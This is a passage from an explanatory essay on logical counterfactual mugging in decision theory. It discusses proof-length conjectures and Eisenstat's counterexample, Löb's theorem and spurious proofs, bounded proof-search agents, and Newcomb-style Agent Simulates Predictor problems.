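The operation involves no false mathematics. A reader asked what the predictor would do with an agent whose code says to pay if a contradiction is provable. Nesov answered that the predictor replaces the call to Pi(n) with a different value, rather than making Pi(n) compute the wrong digit. The result is an ordinary program that runs without contradiction.

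Dai described how this might look to the agent. Suppose the agent runs its code and gets an even digit, and the predictor asks for $100. The digit may be even, or it may be odd and the agent may be an altered copy that the predictor is running to decide on the reward. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as though it didn't know the digit, and pay. An agent that reasons this way can still believe that the digit could not have been different. Dai thought it should be possible to extend updateless decision theory to cover this kind of doubt about one's own code, though he had not worked out the details. Nesov replied that an agent is uncertain only about what its code will do, not about what the code is, and he admitted to serious gaps in his own understanding.

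The main practical difficulty is finding the part of the code to replace. An agent learns the result of a coin toss through a single observation, but its code may not contain the digit's parity as a separate expression. Nesov granted that an agent could compute the parity in obfuscated machine code. He held that the meaning of the problem still determines which calculation to replace, since the predictor must alter whatever the agent uses when it thinks about the digit. This criterion does not give the predictor a method for finding that calculation.

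A commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Long multiplication in decimal uses 3 × 3 as a step and would give 38, but multiplication in binary never uses that step, so it is unclear what should change. Nesov replied by asking which 3 × 3 the commenter meant. He thinks the supposition makes sense only for a procedure in which that fact has a definite location.

An agent can also exploit a replacement that misses something. Another commenter proposed an agent that looks for contradictions between the digit and the rest of its mathematics, and pays only if it finds one. A simple version computes the digit by two unrelated methods:

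```
if (Pi(n) != OtherPi(n)) then Give("$100")
```

If the predictor replaces only the call to Pi(n), an agent can calculate the digit a second way and pay only when the two results disagree. The altered copy finds a disagreement and pays, so the agent collects $10,000, but the agent keeps its $100 when the predictor really asks for money because the results then agree. To prevent this, the predictor has to alter every calculation the agent could use to check the digit. If the predictor used whether 1 is even instead of a digit of pi, that could be most of the agent's arithmetic, because so many calculations depend on that fact.

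### Tell the agent a false digit

The predictor could run the agent's code unchanged, falsely tell it that the 10,001st digit is even, and ask for $100. In a comment on Nesov's post, Dai pointed out that there is an objective answer to what an agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, because the predictor only has to run the agent's code on that input. He thought there was no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit *were* even.

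For an agent that can't or doesn't compute the digit, this is almost exactly the ordinary mugging. The predictor's statement is an observation that could have been different, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in expectation if the agent considers both parities equally likely.

An agent that checks the statement can do slightly better. If it finds the statement is false, it must be in a simulation, because the predictor doesn't lie when it is really asking for money. Paying there costs nothing and earns $10,000. If the statement is true, the request is real and the agent can refuse. The program that pays if Pi(n) is odd does this, and makes $5,000 on average.

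So a capable agent no longer faces a dilemma, because it never has to give up real money for a reward that it knows to be impossible. One commenter accepted this as the right policy for anyone with a calculator more reliable than the predictor's word. But the predictor is no longer answering its original question. It wanted to know what the agent would do after verifying that the digit was even, and this agent has verified that it is odd. The same commenter suggested that the calculator should perhaps give the false answer too. Checking would then provide no evidence, and the agent should pay unconditionally. If the calculator is part of the agent, though, the predictor would again have to alter the agent's code.

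### Change the index instead

If the predictor treats the index n as the coin, as Nesov suggested, it doesn't have to lie or alter the mathematics. To find out what the agent would do in the asking case, the predictor replaces 10,001 with 10,000, where the digit is 8.

```
if (Is_Odd(Pi(10000))) then Give("$100")
```

The program computes 8 and refuses. The program that compares two methods also refuses, because both give 8. Neither gets the reward. Checking doesn't help, because everything the agent hears is true.

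The table gives the average value of four programs under these three kinds of predictor, for someone who considers both parities equally likely.

| Program | Predictor replaces the call to Pi(n) | Predictor states a false parity | Predictor substitutes another index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay if Pi(n) is odd | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Pay if two methods disagree | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
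| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Substituting another index gives sensible results, but it only shows how the agent behaves when a different digit of pi is unfavourable to it. It doesn't show what the agent would do if *this* digit were even. The substitution is also impossible if the predictor's program can only ever use one index, as in Slepnev's single-world version.

The agent also has to assign odds to the facts the predictor might have used. Equal odds seem reasonable for the parity of a distant digit of pi. But suppose the predictor uses the first digit of a number defined by a tower of exponents. Such digits probably follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common and about 61% of first digits are odd. If the predictor asks for money when the first digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth about $3,850. An agent that doesn't know which kind of number the predictor uses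 has to average over the kinds.

### Trust the shorter proof

Another proposal keeps the original digit and compares the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", but the proofs may differ greatly in length. For an agent that pays whenever the predictor asks, the first statement follows from reading a line of code. Proving the second requires calculating that the digit is odd and then using the contradiction with the assumption that it is even. Under the proposal, the predictor should believe whichever statement has the much shorter proof, so it expects this agent to pay.

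For the program that pays if Pi(n) is odd, the rule predicts refusal. Assuming that the digit is even makes the test fail at once, whereas a proof that the program pays has to go through the calculation. The rule also seems to handle scattered computations better than code replacement does. The assumption applies to every part of the program that provably computes the digit, so both methods should return an even digit and the program that compares them should refuse. This works only if the proof that the methods are correct is shorter than a proof that calculates the digit.

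If there is a short proof that the digit is odd, then assuming it is even quickly leads to a contradiction, which gives short proofs both that the agent would pay and that it wouldn't. One reader asked why an agent should lose the reward just because it can't arrange an even shorter proof that it would pay. One reply was that perhaps a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. That would explain why paying because of a digit of pi seems more reasonable than paying because 0 is even. But this requirement fits people badly, since many mathematical problems that people can't solve have solutions shorter than any good prediction of whether a given person would hand over $100. Proof lengths also depend on which theorems one takes as axioms, so two agents may rank the same pair of statements differently.

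Scott Garrabrant proposed a general form of the rule at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. He conjectured that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not Y", then Y is a genuine counterfactual consequence of X. Participants looked for counterexamples but at first found none, and they nicknamed the conjecture the "trolljecture". Sam Eisenstat then found a counterexample and presented it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The counterexample consists of an agent, A, and a universe, U, which returns the agent's payoff. PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

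```
U:  if A takes action 2, return 5
    if A takes action 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
    if A takes action 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0

A:  search for a proof in PA that if A takes action 1, U returns 10
    if the search succeeds, take action 1
    if it fails, take action 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems that action 1 would earn the agent 10. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency. The agent doesn't find the proof it is looking for, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. More surprisingly, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The argument runs as follows, reasoning inside PA:

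1. Suppose that A takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise U would return 0.
2. A takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. PA can also verify that the search succeeds, so PA proves that A takes action 1.
3. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove that action 1 leads to 0. This is the same as saying that PA remains consistent if one adds the supposition from step 1 as an axiom.
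4. So PA with that extra axiom proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The supposition therefore contradicts PA, which means that PA proves that action 1 leads to 0.

PA has no proof that action 1 would lead to anything other than 0, so the conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. It also implies that PA would be inconsistent in that case, as though the agent's choice could make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat traced the error to the inference from the agent's action back to the successful search that would have caused it. That inference is logically valid, but a counterfactual should change the action and its effects while leaving its causes fixed. Nesov's replacement respects this distinction between causes and effects, provided that the predictor can find the right piece of code.

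The conjecture still fails when the agent's computing power is limited. Suppose A searches only through proofs up to some length n. The misleading proof is still short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 leads to 10, because a proof can trace A's computation and show that it takes action 2, which makes any statement beginning "if A takes action 1" true. But this proof must be longer than n, since otherwise A would have found it and taken action 1. The misleading proof is therefore much shorter.

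Eisenstat's example shows that a short proof isn't enough in general, so a predictor that relies on the rule needs some other reason to trust it for digits of pi. The example concerns an agent's own action, however, so it is not a mugging in which the predictor misjudges someone by using the rule.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding the facts one wants to hold fixed, such as the consistency of PA, to the axioms. It then scores each conclusion by comparing the shortest proofs for and against it. In Eisenstat's example, there is now a short proof that action 1 leads to 10, while the proof that it leads to 0 is longer because it still goes through Gödel's theorem. The score can approach certainty only if it takes a long proof to derive a contradiction from the supposition. A mathematician could say a good deal about what would follow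 if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long, but very little about what would follow from an obvious falsehood. This matches the intuition about pi and 0, but not perfectly, since mathematicians before Russell's paradox reasoned sensibly in naive set theory even though a contradiction was only a few steps away.

Eisenstat found a counterexample to the repaired version too. In a discussion of *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, he said the counterexample wasn't deep, since it is easy to generate statements that are hard to evaluate. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for logical uncertainty. The variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but whether a predictor should act on those answers is a separate question.

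### Rewriting oneself to suit the predictor

Three of the four programs in the table never pay when the predictor really asks. They differ only in what they do when the predictor lies to them or alters them, and that difference can be worth $10,000. Dai had argued in 2009 that if there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were even, the answer computed is more or less arbitrary and depends on the details of the predictor's code. An agent that knew this code and expected a large enough reward would rewrite itself to make the predictor compute the profitable answer. Different predictors call for different changes, so Dai concluded that no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent if such problems count. He exempted physical coins and predictors that merely tell the agent something false.

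Nesov thought Dai was trusting an intuition about which facts one can vary, and saw no point at which the operation stops making sense. He accepted that a lot depends on what the predictor takes the question to mean. He thought the logical mugging mostly specifies this, but said that an intuitive grasp would not be enough in other problems. That is a fair defence for an agent with a single, visible procedure for computing the digit, but it doesn't help if an agent computes the digit in two places. Dai's argument requires only that some agents do this.

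One can also deny that such problems count. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call a problem unfair if it rewards agents directly for their decision procedures. Their example is a predictor that rewards exactly those agents whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first action. They consider it fair to reward agents for predictions about what they will do. By this standard, a predictor that replaces a single call to Pi(n) looks unfair, because it rewards one program and not another for how they are written, even though both would refuse every real request.

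Yudkowsky and Soares can't set the whole subject aside this way, however, because their theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if the fixed mathematical function it computes had a different output, which is an impossible supposition. Kocurek notes that they admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. He argues that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for people but may hold for artificial agents.

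A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed a different limit on fair simulations: the predictor may show a copy of the agent any evidence the agent expects it might see, but may not give the copy entirely different prior beliefs. An agent might rewrite itself because a predictor threatened everything it cared about, but that would not show that its way of deciding was inconsistent. An agent that has not yet computed the digit expects that it might be even, but if the agent already knows the digit is odd, the predictor's simulation comes closer to editing its mind.

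### How the predictor came to ask about this fact

Another participant in that discussion wanted the agent to stop pretending to be ignorant of mathematics. If the predictor asks for money because the second prime isn't 4, the agent should use its real uncertainty about how the predictor chose that statement, which requires setting aside its knowledge that the predictor chose it. The participant was unsure how to remove that knowledge cleanly, or how far back to go, since one could in principle start from the initial conditions of the universe.

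This doesn't mean the agent should adopt the predictor's odds. The reply gave the example of a predictor that asks for $10 in the real world and offers $1 million in a world that the agent considered incredibly unlikely from the start. The agent has no reason to accept a bad deal just because the predictor thought the other world was likely. The first participant came to agree that one probably shouldn't pay over the second prime, and thought the difficulty lay more in understanding a predictor that evaluates logical counterfactuals than in designing the agent.

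Paying is pointless if the predictor searches for false statements so that it can demand money, but a selection method can be fair without being random. One commenter imagined a predictor that looks at the 10^10th digit of pi because people have ten fingers, and gives a reward if the digit is 0, 2 or 5, numbers it got from the positions of letters in the alphabet. Another replied that someone who could verify that these were the only reasons should assign the reward a probability of 0.3, even if the predictor had used the tenth digit, which anyone can look up. If the predictor used this method to run the mugging, a policy of paying would be worth 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.7 × 100 = $2,930. The right odds are less clear for a predictor that runs the shortest program that implements a logical mugging.

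The predictor can remove the doubt by tossing an ordinary coin to decide which parity loses. It then doesn't matter how obvious the mathematical fact is. Suppose the predictor uses the number 0, and the coin decides whether it asks for $100 when the number is even or when it is odd. An agent that hears "0 is even, so please pay" knows that the coin could have made even numbers win, and that a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. To find out whether the agent would have paid, the predictor only has to simulate it with the other result of the toss, where 0 is still even.

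## What happens when agent and predictor search for proofs of limited length?

An agent that can find only short proofs can't settle a hard digit of pi, so it has a reason to treat the digit as open. In 2018 a commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* used this idea to build a model of the logical mugging. The two had been arguing about reflective consistency. The commenter thought theories that recommend refusing to pay were a waste of time, since an AI wouldn't keep them for long. Demski replied that updatelessness, as first conceived, might be incompatible with logical induction. In that case, one might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what one wanted from it.

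Demski illustrated the difficulty with a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. The agent must decide how many of the known shortcuts for testing primes to use before it judges whether the gamble is a good one. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and the predictor pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so a policy of paying loses about $56 on average. If the agent notices that the number is odd, the chance of a prime doubles and the policy loses only about $12. If it also notices that the number isn't a multiple of 3, the policy gains about $32. A full test would then show that the number isn't prime. The advice can change with each further calculation, and the problem doesn't specify when the agent should stop calculating.

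A limit on proof length sets a stopping point, because the agent uses everything it can prove within the limit and nothing else.

### Choosing an action by searching for proofs

The simplest agent of this kind appears in Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*. Someone offers it chocolate. If it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate, it says yes, and otherwise it says no. Soares and Fallenstein describe a more general version that chooses among policies. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that some policy leads to that outcome. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof.

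This algorithm doesn't need to be told which parts of the world contain copies or predictions of it, because any proof that a policy leads to an outcome must take them into account. However, no ordinary program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A program that searches only proofs up to a fixed length avoids this problem, and Slepnev describes such programs as "almost" equivalent to the unlimited version.

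In the logical mugging, unlimited search is harmful. An agent with no limit on proof length would prove that the digit has the losing parity, and it could then prove anything about the reward case, such as that refusing earns a million dollars there.

Actions raise a similar problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent with three options, Low (worth 1), Medium (worth 2) and High (worth 3), whose code always picks Low. One can prove in arithmetic that this agent doesn't pick Medium, and therefore also that if it picks Medium, it gets 3. An algorithm that assesses the agent's options by looking for proofs may then identify Medium as the best policy.

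An algorithm that assesses its own options is partly protected against proofs that it won't adopt a certain policy. If it found such a proof, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, and it would adopt the policy. That would make the first proof wrong, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. When the search is limited, such a proof may exist but be too long for the agent to find, as in Eisenstat's counterexample.

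This protection depends on how the agent uses what it proves. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), described an agent that can go wrong when a separate program hands it a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works the problem out for itself. A malicious program can hand it a *spurious proof*, which is logically valid but misleading about the actions the agent won't take. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger.

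Suppose action 1 pays $5 and action 2 pays $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets $5, and if it takes action 2 it gets at most $5". If the agent finds a valid proof of S, it takes action 1, which makes S true. The first half is true because action 1 pays $5, and the second half is true only because the agent doesn't take action 2.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The circular argument therefore yields an actual proof, and an agent that receives this misleading proof settles for $5.

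### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

The ordinary Löb's theorem puts no bound on the length of the proof of S, so an agent with a limited search might never find it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version that covers limited searches. It measures the length of a proof in characters, because a three-line proof is useless if its first line is too long for any computer to store.

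The theorem concerns a family of statements, p(k), one for each whole number k. Suppose a theory proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the theory also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate if k is large. A proof that they cooperate would lead each of them to cooperate, so the bounded theorem applies. Many people expect both searches to fail, because each FairBot's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen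 try the question without hints, himself included, got it wrong at first.

FairBot is relevant to the mugging because neither program needs to be powerful enough to run the other. One could write a mugger that pays the prize if it proves that the agent would hand over the money, and an agent that hands over the money if it proves that the mugger would predict this. With an ordinary coin, Critch's reasoning suggests that such an agent pays, even if the two have similar proof-length limits. But it would pay regardless of the price and the prize, because it never compares paying with refusing. The 2018 model includes this comparison, and makes prediction simple by giving the predictor a much higher limit than the agent.

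### Short, medium and long proofs

In the model, Coin() is True in the asking case and False in the reward case. The agent can search all short proofs. The predictor can search all medium-length ones, which are long enough to trace everything the agent does. Proving whether Coin() is True or False takes a long proof, which neither can find.

```
World():
    if Coin() = True and Agent() = pay:
        return -100
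    if Coin() = False and some medium proof shows that
            "if Coin() = True, then Agent() = pay":
        return 10000
    otherwise return 0

Agent():
    look through every short proof of a statement of this form:
        "if Agent() = X, then
             World() = Y if Coin() = True, and
             World() = Z if Coin() = False"
    return the X with the highest Y + Z
```

The medium limit has to be much larger than the short one, because a proof that traces the agent's search has to account for every string the agent checks. If proofs use 50 different symbols and the agent's limit is 20 symbols, there are already about 10^34 strings, and the medium limit grows roughly exponentially as the short limit increases.

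The agent adds Y and Z, which gives the two cases equal weight. This weighting is built into the model and does not come from the agent's search. A coin with uneven odds, such as one based on the first digit of a huge power, would need different weights, and the agent would need some other way to find them.

The agent can work out what paying is worth as follows:

1. Suppose that Agent() = pay.
2. If the coin is True, World() returns −100.
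3. Medium proofs can trace the agent's search, so some medium proof shows that it pays. The same proof shows that it pays if the coin is True.
4. So if the coin is False, World() returns 10,000.

This takes only a short proof, because the agent has to show that the medium proof in step 3 exists, not write it out. By assumption, a short proof is enough to show this. Paying yields a total of $9,900, twice the $4,950 average of the ordinary mugging.

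If the agent refuses, World() returns 0 when the coin is True. When the coin is False, the result depends on whether the predictor finds a proof that the agent would have paid.

| Agent's choice | Coin True | Coin False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Refuse, and the predictor finds no proof of payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, and the predictor finds a proof of payment anyway | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

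The last row is possible because the predictor looks for a proof of a conditional statement, "if the coin is True, the agent pays". If the predictor can prove that the coin is False, this statement is then true of every agent, including one that always refuses. The agent would then do $100 better in total by refusing. It pays unless it finds a short proof that puts it in the last row.

### Can the agent prove that refusing is better?

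Suppose the agent finds a short proof that refusing totals 10,000, and so it refuses. The commenter argues that this can happen only if some medium proof shows that the agent pays if the coin is True. Another medium proof, which traces the agent's search, shows that it refuses. Together they prove that the coin is False, but in this model only a long proof can do that. So the agent never finds a short proof that refusing totals 10,000, and it pays.

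The argument works as it stands if the coin is in fact False and the axioms prove only true statements. The agent has proved that if it refuses and the coin is False, World() returns 10,000. The agent does refuse, so World() must return 10,000, which happens only if the predictor has found its medium proof. The two medium proofs then combine as described. The combined proof is about twice the medium length, so "long" has to mean somewhat longer than that.

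If the coin is True, the agent's statement about what happens when the coin is False is true whatever the predictor would have done, because its condition is false. Its truth therefore doesn't show that the predictor's medium proof exists. The consistency of arithmetic protects the agent from spurious proofs about the action it takes, but it doesn't help here, because the false condition is about the coin.

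One can close the gap by using the fact that the agent has *proved* the statement:

1. Combine the agent's short proof with the proof that traces its search and shows that it refuses. The result is a proof, of about medium length, that if the coin is False, then some medium proof shows that the agent pays if the coin is True.
2. Suppose that medium proof exists. Then, as before, it combines with the trace to prove that the coin is False. But the coin is True, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood.
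3. Suppose it doesn't exist. Then one can prove that it doesn't by checking every string of medium length. Together with step 1, this proves that the coin is True.

The length of the proof in step 3 is roughly exponential in the medium length. This proof contradicts the model's assumption only if settling the coin takes an even longer proof. The original argument assumes only that settling the coin takes a long proof, without specifying how long, so it needs this stronger assumption when the coin is True.

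The extra assumption matters for some coins. Suppose a brief rule generates an enormous puzzle, and the coin is False if the puzzle has a solution and True if it has none. If there is a solution, writing it out and checking it takes only a medium proof, but showing that there is none may take a long proof. Suppose there is no solution and only a long proof can show this. The coin is then True, but neither the agent nor the predictor can prove it. The agent can still show with a short proof that if the coin were False, the puzzle would have a solution, so some medium proof would show that the coin is False, and the predictor would reward everyone. The agent therefore finds that refusing totals 10,000, and it refuses.

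The agent is right about this predictor, which would reward everyone if the puzzle had a solution. The problem arises because only one of the coin's two outcomes is hard to prove. Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for proving either parity of a distant digit of pi, so the model fits such digits better.

The agent might also find a short proof that assigns some other payoff to refusing, such as a million dollars if the coin is True. World() can't return a million dollars, so such a proof, together with the trace of the agent refusing, would prove that the coin isn't True, again without a long proof. The agent could refuse only on the basis of the last row of the table.

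### The agent doesn't know that the coin is hard

The commenter thought this apparent success for updatelessness had a "huge problem". The argument that the agent pays assumes that the coin is hard, which only someone outside the model knows. The agent can't rule out that the coin is False and has a medium proof, in which case the predictor would reward every agent, so it can't tell whether refusing would yield a total of 0 or 10,000.

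To prove that the total is 0, the agent would have to show that no medium-length proof leads the predictor to expect payment. A contradiction implies every statement, so if a medium-length proof could derive one, a medium-length proof could also show that the agent pays. Showing that the predictor finds no such proof is therefore at least as hard as showing that no medium-length proof derives a contradiction.

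An obstacle here is a bounded version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory has no short proof that it is free of contradictions in proofs up to some much greater length. The theorem's proof uses a program, R, that searches through proofs up to a fixed length for one that shows whether R itself will print something. If R finds a proof that it won't print, it prints. If it finds a proof that it will, or finds neither, it stops without printing.

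1. If R finds a proof of either kind, it makes that proof wrong. A trace of what R does then contradicts the proof it found, so the theory contains a contradiction of limited length.
2. Suppose the theory had a short proof that it contains no contradiction up to that length. It could then prove, almost as briefly, that R finds nothing and so prints nothing.
3. That proof is short enough for R to find. R finds it and prints, so the theory is inconsistent after all.

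In the mugging, the agent may assume while looking for its proof that it refuses and that the coin is False. The bounded theorem rules out the proof only if these assumptions don't help to establish consistency. It is hard to see how they could help when the coin is a digit of pi, but one could construct a coin for which they do.

So the agent has a total of 9,900 for paying and none for refusing. It pays because it chooses the highest total it has found. According to the commenter, it gets the right answer "only because it can't figure out what happens in case of False", where False means refusing.

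The agent's decision to pay has little to do with whether paying is worthwhile, because it also pays when the stakes are reversed. Suppose the predictor asks for $10,000 in the asking case and offers $100 in the reward case. The agent can prove that paying totals −9,900. Refusing totals 0, but the agent can't prove it, for the same reason as before. Since −9,900 is the highest total it has found, it pays. An agent that knew the total for refusing would pay in the original problem and refuse in this one.

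Giving the agent more computing power doesn't help as long as the predictor is strong enough to simulate it. If the agent searches through longer proofs, the predictor needs even longer ones to trace what the agent does. The agent then has to rule out contradictions up to the predictor's new limit, which is again longer than its own.

One could instead give the agent an axiom that no proof of roughly medium length shows the coin to be False. The agent could then reason that if it refuses, some medium-length proof shows that it refuses. In that case there can be no medium-length proof that it pays if the coin is True, because the two proofs together would show the coin to be False, contrary to the axiom. It would conclude that refusing totals 0 and that paying is better, and with the stakes reversed it would correctly refuse. But the agent would have to take the axiom on trust, because an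 agent that learns only by proof can't show that a coin is hard to settle when it can't settle the coin itself.

### Confidence without proof

The commenter expected the same difficulty to remain if the agent used logical induction instead of proof search. To use easy reasoning to work out what would happen if it refused, an agent has to know that easy reasoning won't happen to settle how the coin landed, and it can't know this even when it is true.

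Demski didn't see why, since an agent that assigns probabilities can guess that a particular coin is hard, either from experience or from the kind of assumption that cryptographers make. Much of modern encryption, for example, assumes that nobody can factor certain large numbers in a reasonable time. No one has proved this, but people have tried for decades to factor such numbers quickly and failed, and banks rely on the assumption every day. Demski argued that an agent without such grounds for confidence is right to think that the coin might be easy, and should allow for the chance that the predictor will work it out.

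Let h be the probability that, in the reward case, the predictor's search settles the coin and so leads it to reward everyone. With each case equally likely, paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth 5,000h dollars. Paying is better as long as h is below 0.99, so the agent needs to be only a little over 1% confident that the search won't settle the coin. If it thinks the coin is more likely hard than easy, paying is better by a wide margin. With the stakes reversed, paying loses $4,950 on average and refusing can't lose anything, so the agent refuses whatever h is.

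This answers most of the objection, which assumes that an agent without a proof has no basis for a decision. The commenter partly conceded, accepting that logical induction might quickly assign high probability to the coin being hard. If so, it seemed easy to the commenter to build an updateless agent, which could use its early beliefs to choose a successor program after a short fixed time.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs still has to estimate what would happen if it refused to pay. Soares and Fallenstein warn that doing this by conditioning on the action may bring back the problems of evidential decision theory. An agent that is certain it will pay can't condition on refusing. An agent that is almost certain can, but the resulting probabilities may reflect whatever would have caused such an unlikely choice. They give the example of an agent that will take the best action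 only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, the agent expects to be damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset.

The proof-searching agent in the mugging has this kind of fault. It refuses only if it finds a proof that refusing totals 10,000, and for a coin such as a digit of pi, finding one would mean that the coin was much easier than it seemed. Learning that the agent will refuse is therefore strong evidence that the predictor rewards everyone. Someone who estimated h from that evidence might put it above 0.99 and conclude that refusing is better, even though refusing doesn't make the coin easier. Experience with cryptography can justify a low value of h for the coin as it stands, but to use that value when it considers refusing, the agent must hold the coin's difficulty fixed while it varies its own choice.

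## What if the agent can compute the predictor's prediction?

The predictor in the proof-search model is strong enough to trace everything the agent does. A weaker predictor may run out of time before the agent decides, so it needs a rule for what to predict in that case. Suppose the coin is ordinary and the predictor runs the agent's program for T steps to see how it would respond to a request for $100. If the program hasn't answered by then, the predictor assumes it would refuse.

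An agent that pays within T steps expects the usual $4,950. One that takes longer to reach the same answer hands over $100 in the asking case and receives nothing in the reward case, so it loses $50 on average. A different predictor might treat an unfinished run as payment, and slow agents would then get the prize whatever they did when asked.

| Agent | Unfinished run counts as refusal | Unfinished run counts as payment |
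|---|---|---|
| Pays within T steps | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pays after T steps | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Refuses within T steps | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses after T steps | $0 | $5,000 |

A slow agent gets the same forecast whether it pays or refuses, so it does $50 better by refusing under either rule. Under the first rule, an agent never loses by giving the same answer sooner, but under the second, an agent that plans to refuse earns $5,000 by waiting T steps first.

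An agent may not know T. If it thinks it has a probability s of finishing in time, then under the first rule paying is worth 5,000s − 50 dollars, which is positive when s is above 1%. To make sure, it might run the predictor itself. But the predictor's run contains a copy of the agent, which also starts by running the predictor, so the copy uses up its T steps without answering. The real agent has more time, so it sees the predictor run out of time and forecast refusal. It concludes that paying can't earn the prize, and refuses. Its average is $0, while a weaker agent that paid at once would have expected $4,950.

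### Is this a fair test?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that in a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The T-step predictor never looks at which decision theory an agent follows. Yet if two agents both pay, one can end up with $4,950 and the other with −$50, so their final choices don't determine what they get.

One could reply that answering late is also behaviour, since a program can choose both its running time and its output with the consequences in mind. On this view, the first rule is harsh but fair, because any agent can do well by paying promptly. The second rule is harder to defend as a test of good decisions, because the agent that scores highest wastes time and then refuses to pay.

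The definition doesn't settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how or why an agent makes the profitable choice doesn't matter to their predictor, as long as the agent does so predictably. But a slow predictor may be unable to predict an agent that a fast one can. They also admit that they can't yet state fairness precisely. A game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of one particular agent depends only on actions, yet that agent always loses.

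### Agent Simulates Predictor

The same trouble is better known from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the agent's choice cannot change what is inside. But agents that take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for agents that take both.

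In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can still reason about it. The post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes a description of the problem by Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, and credits Slepnev with a formal model of it. The agent loses as follows:

1. It runs the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
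2. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If the box is empty, the figures are $1,000 and $0. The agent takes both either way.
3. The predictor can see this without running the agent. It only has to know that the agent will compute the prediction and then take the extra $1,000 whatever it finds.
4. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

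The prediction is correct, so the agent has no mistake to exploit. An agent that couldn't compute the prediction, but trusted the predictor to be right, would take one box and get $1,000,000. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it can compute the prediction.

The updateless algorithms of the time were not immune to this. They set aside what an agent observes, so an updateless agent would still take one box if someone opened the opaque box in front of it, for the same reason that it pays in Counterfactual Mugging. But here the agent learns the prediction by calculating, and the algorithms did not set aside what they calculated. They used everything they could prove before comparing policies, and they had no rule for when to stop calculating.

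Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, without simulating the predictor. That would work here, but the agent's programmer would have to know that simulation does harm in this problem. People wanted a general theory under which the agent would stop by itself in such cases. Another reader wondered whether the agent might prove that relying on any long proof leads to only $1,000. It could, and it could even find the long proof safely if it then ignored the result, but the existing algorithms had no way to ignore a proof they had found. Policy selection, a later proposal, avoids the need to ignore a proof by fixing the policy before the agent has computed the prediction.

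Another remedy is to change what the agent supposes when it considers each option. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have an agent suppose that a fixed mathematical function has a different output from its actual one. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain option. Such agents are possible, so this supposition involves no false mathematics. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that supposed it was the kind that takes one box would have no obvious reason to hold the computed prediction fixed, since the predictor would have reasoned differently about that kind of agent. It would still need to work out what the predictor would have concluded.

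### Computing power or trust?

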